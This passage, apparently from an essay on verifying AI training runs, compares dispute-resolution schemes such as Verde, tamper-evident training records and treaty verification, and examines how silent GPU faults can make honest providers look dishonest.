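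*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), also from Gensyn, uses exact agreement to settle disputes. A client gives the same training job to two providers. If their final hashes differ, a referee compares hashes of earlier checkpoints to find the interval where the providers first disagreed. The providers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints until the disagreement is narrowed to one step. The referee then compares the hashes of the individual operations in that step and recalculates only the first operation whose hashes differ. The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest.

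SDCHunter narrows down a hardware fault in almost the same way, so fault handling already contributes much to defending against tampering. A company that has prepared for silent corruption may have deterministic software, hashes of its training state, a procedure for finding the first wrong operation, and a record of which devices have failed before. Verification research mostly lacks such a record, and needs one because Verde assumes that honest providers always agree bit for bit.

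A silent fault breaks that assumption. If an honest provider used 1,000 GPUs for 30 days and had one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, as ByteDance did, it would have about a 32% chance of at least one corrupted calculation. The referee would then find the wrong operation and declare the provider dishonest. Letting the provider repeat that operation on another GPU before the verdict would prevent most such mistakes. But the provider should have to hand over the suspect device for testing, or at least show that its record fits a fault, so that a dishonest provider can't blame every discovered change on a bad chip.

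Fault handling also leaves the company in charge of its own evidence, so its engineers could alter the hashes and the device records together. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes records designed for a trainer who would do that. Each entry contains a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the weights, and is cryptographically linked to the previous entry so that nobody can change earlier entries undetected. The system then replays randomly selected steps. For a model with two billion weights, this increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or copy the disguised software that creates the records.

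Other approaches have different weaknesses. *OVIG* (2026) notes that trusted hardware, which certifies what a machine has run, depends on secure hardware isolation. Cryptographic proofs don't depend on this isolation, but Arun and colleagues estimate that creating one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation it proves. None of these methods makes poisoned data harmless. They can commit the trainer to a particular dataset, but someone still has to inspect it.

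Governments might use similar checks to enforce a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a country hand over the full record of a training run so that a data center trusted by both sides can repeat parts of it. It also suggests that individual chips occasionally save signed snapshots of their memory, which it describes as feasible within one to five years. At ByteDance's incident rate, 16,384 GPUs would have a genuine hardware error about every five days, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how many mismatches to expect and what evidence would count as proof of a fault.
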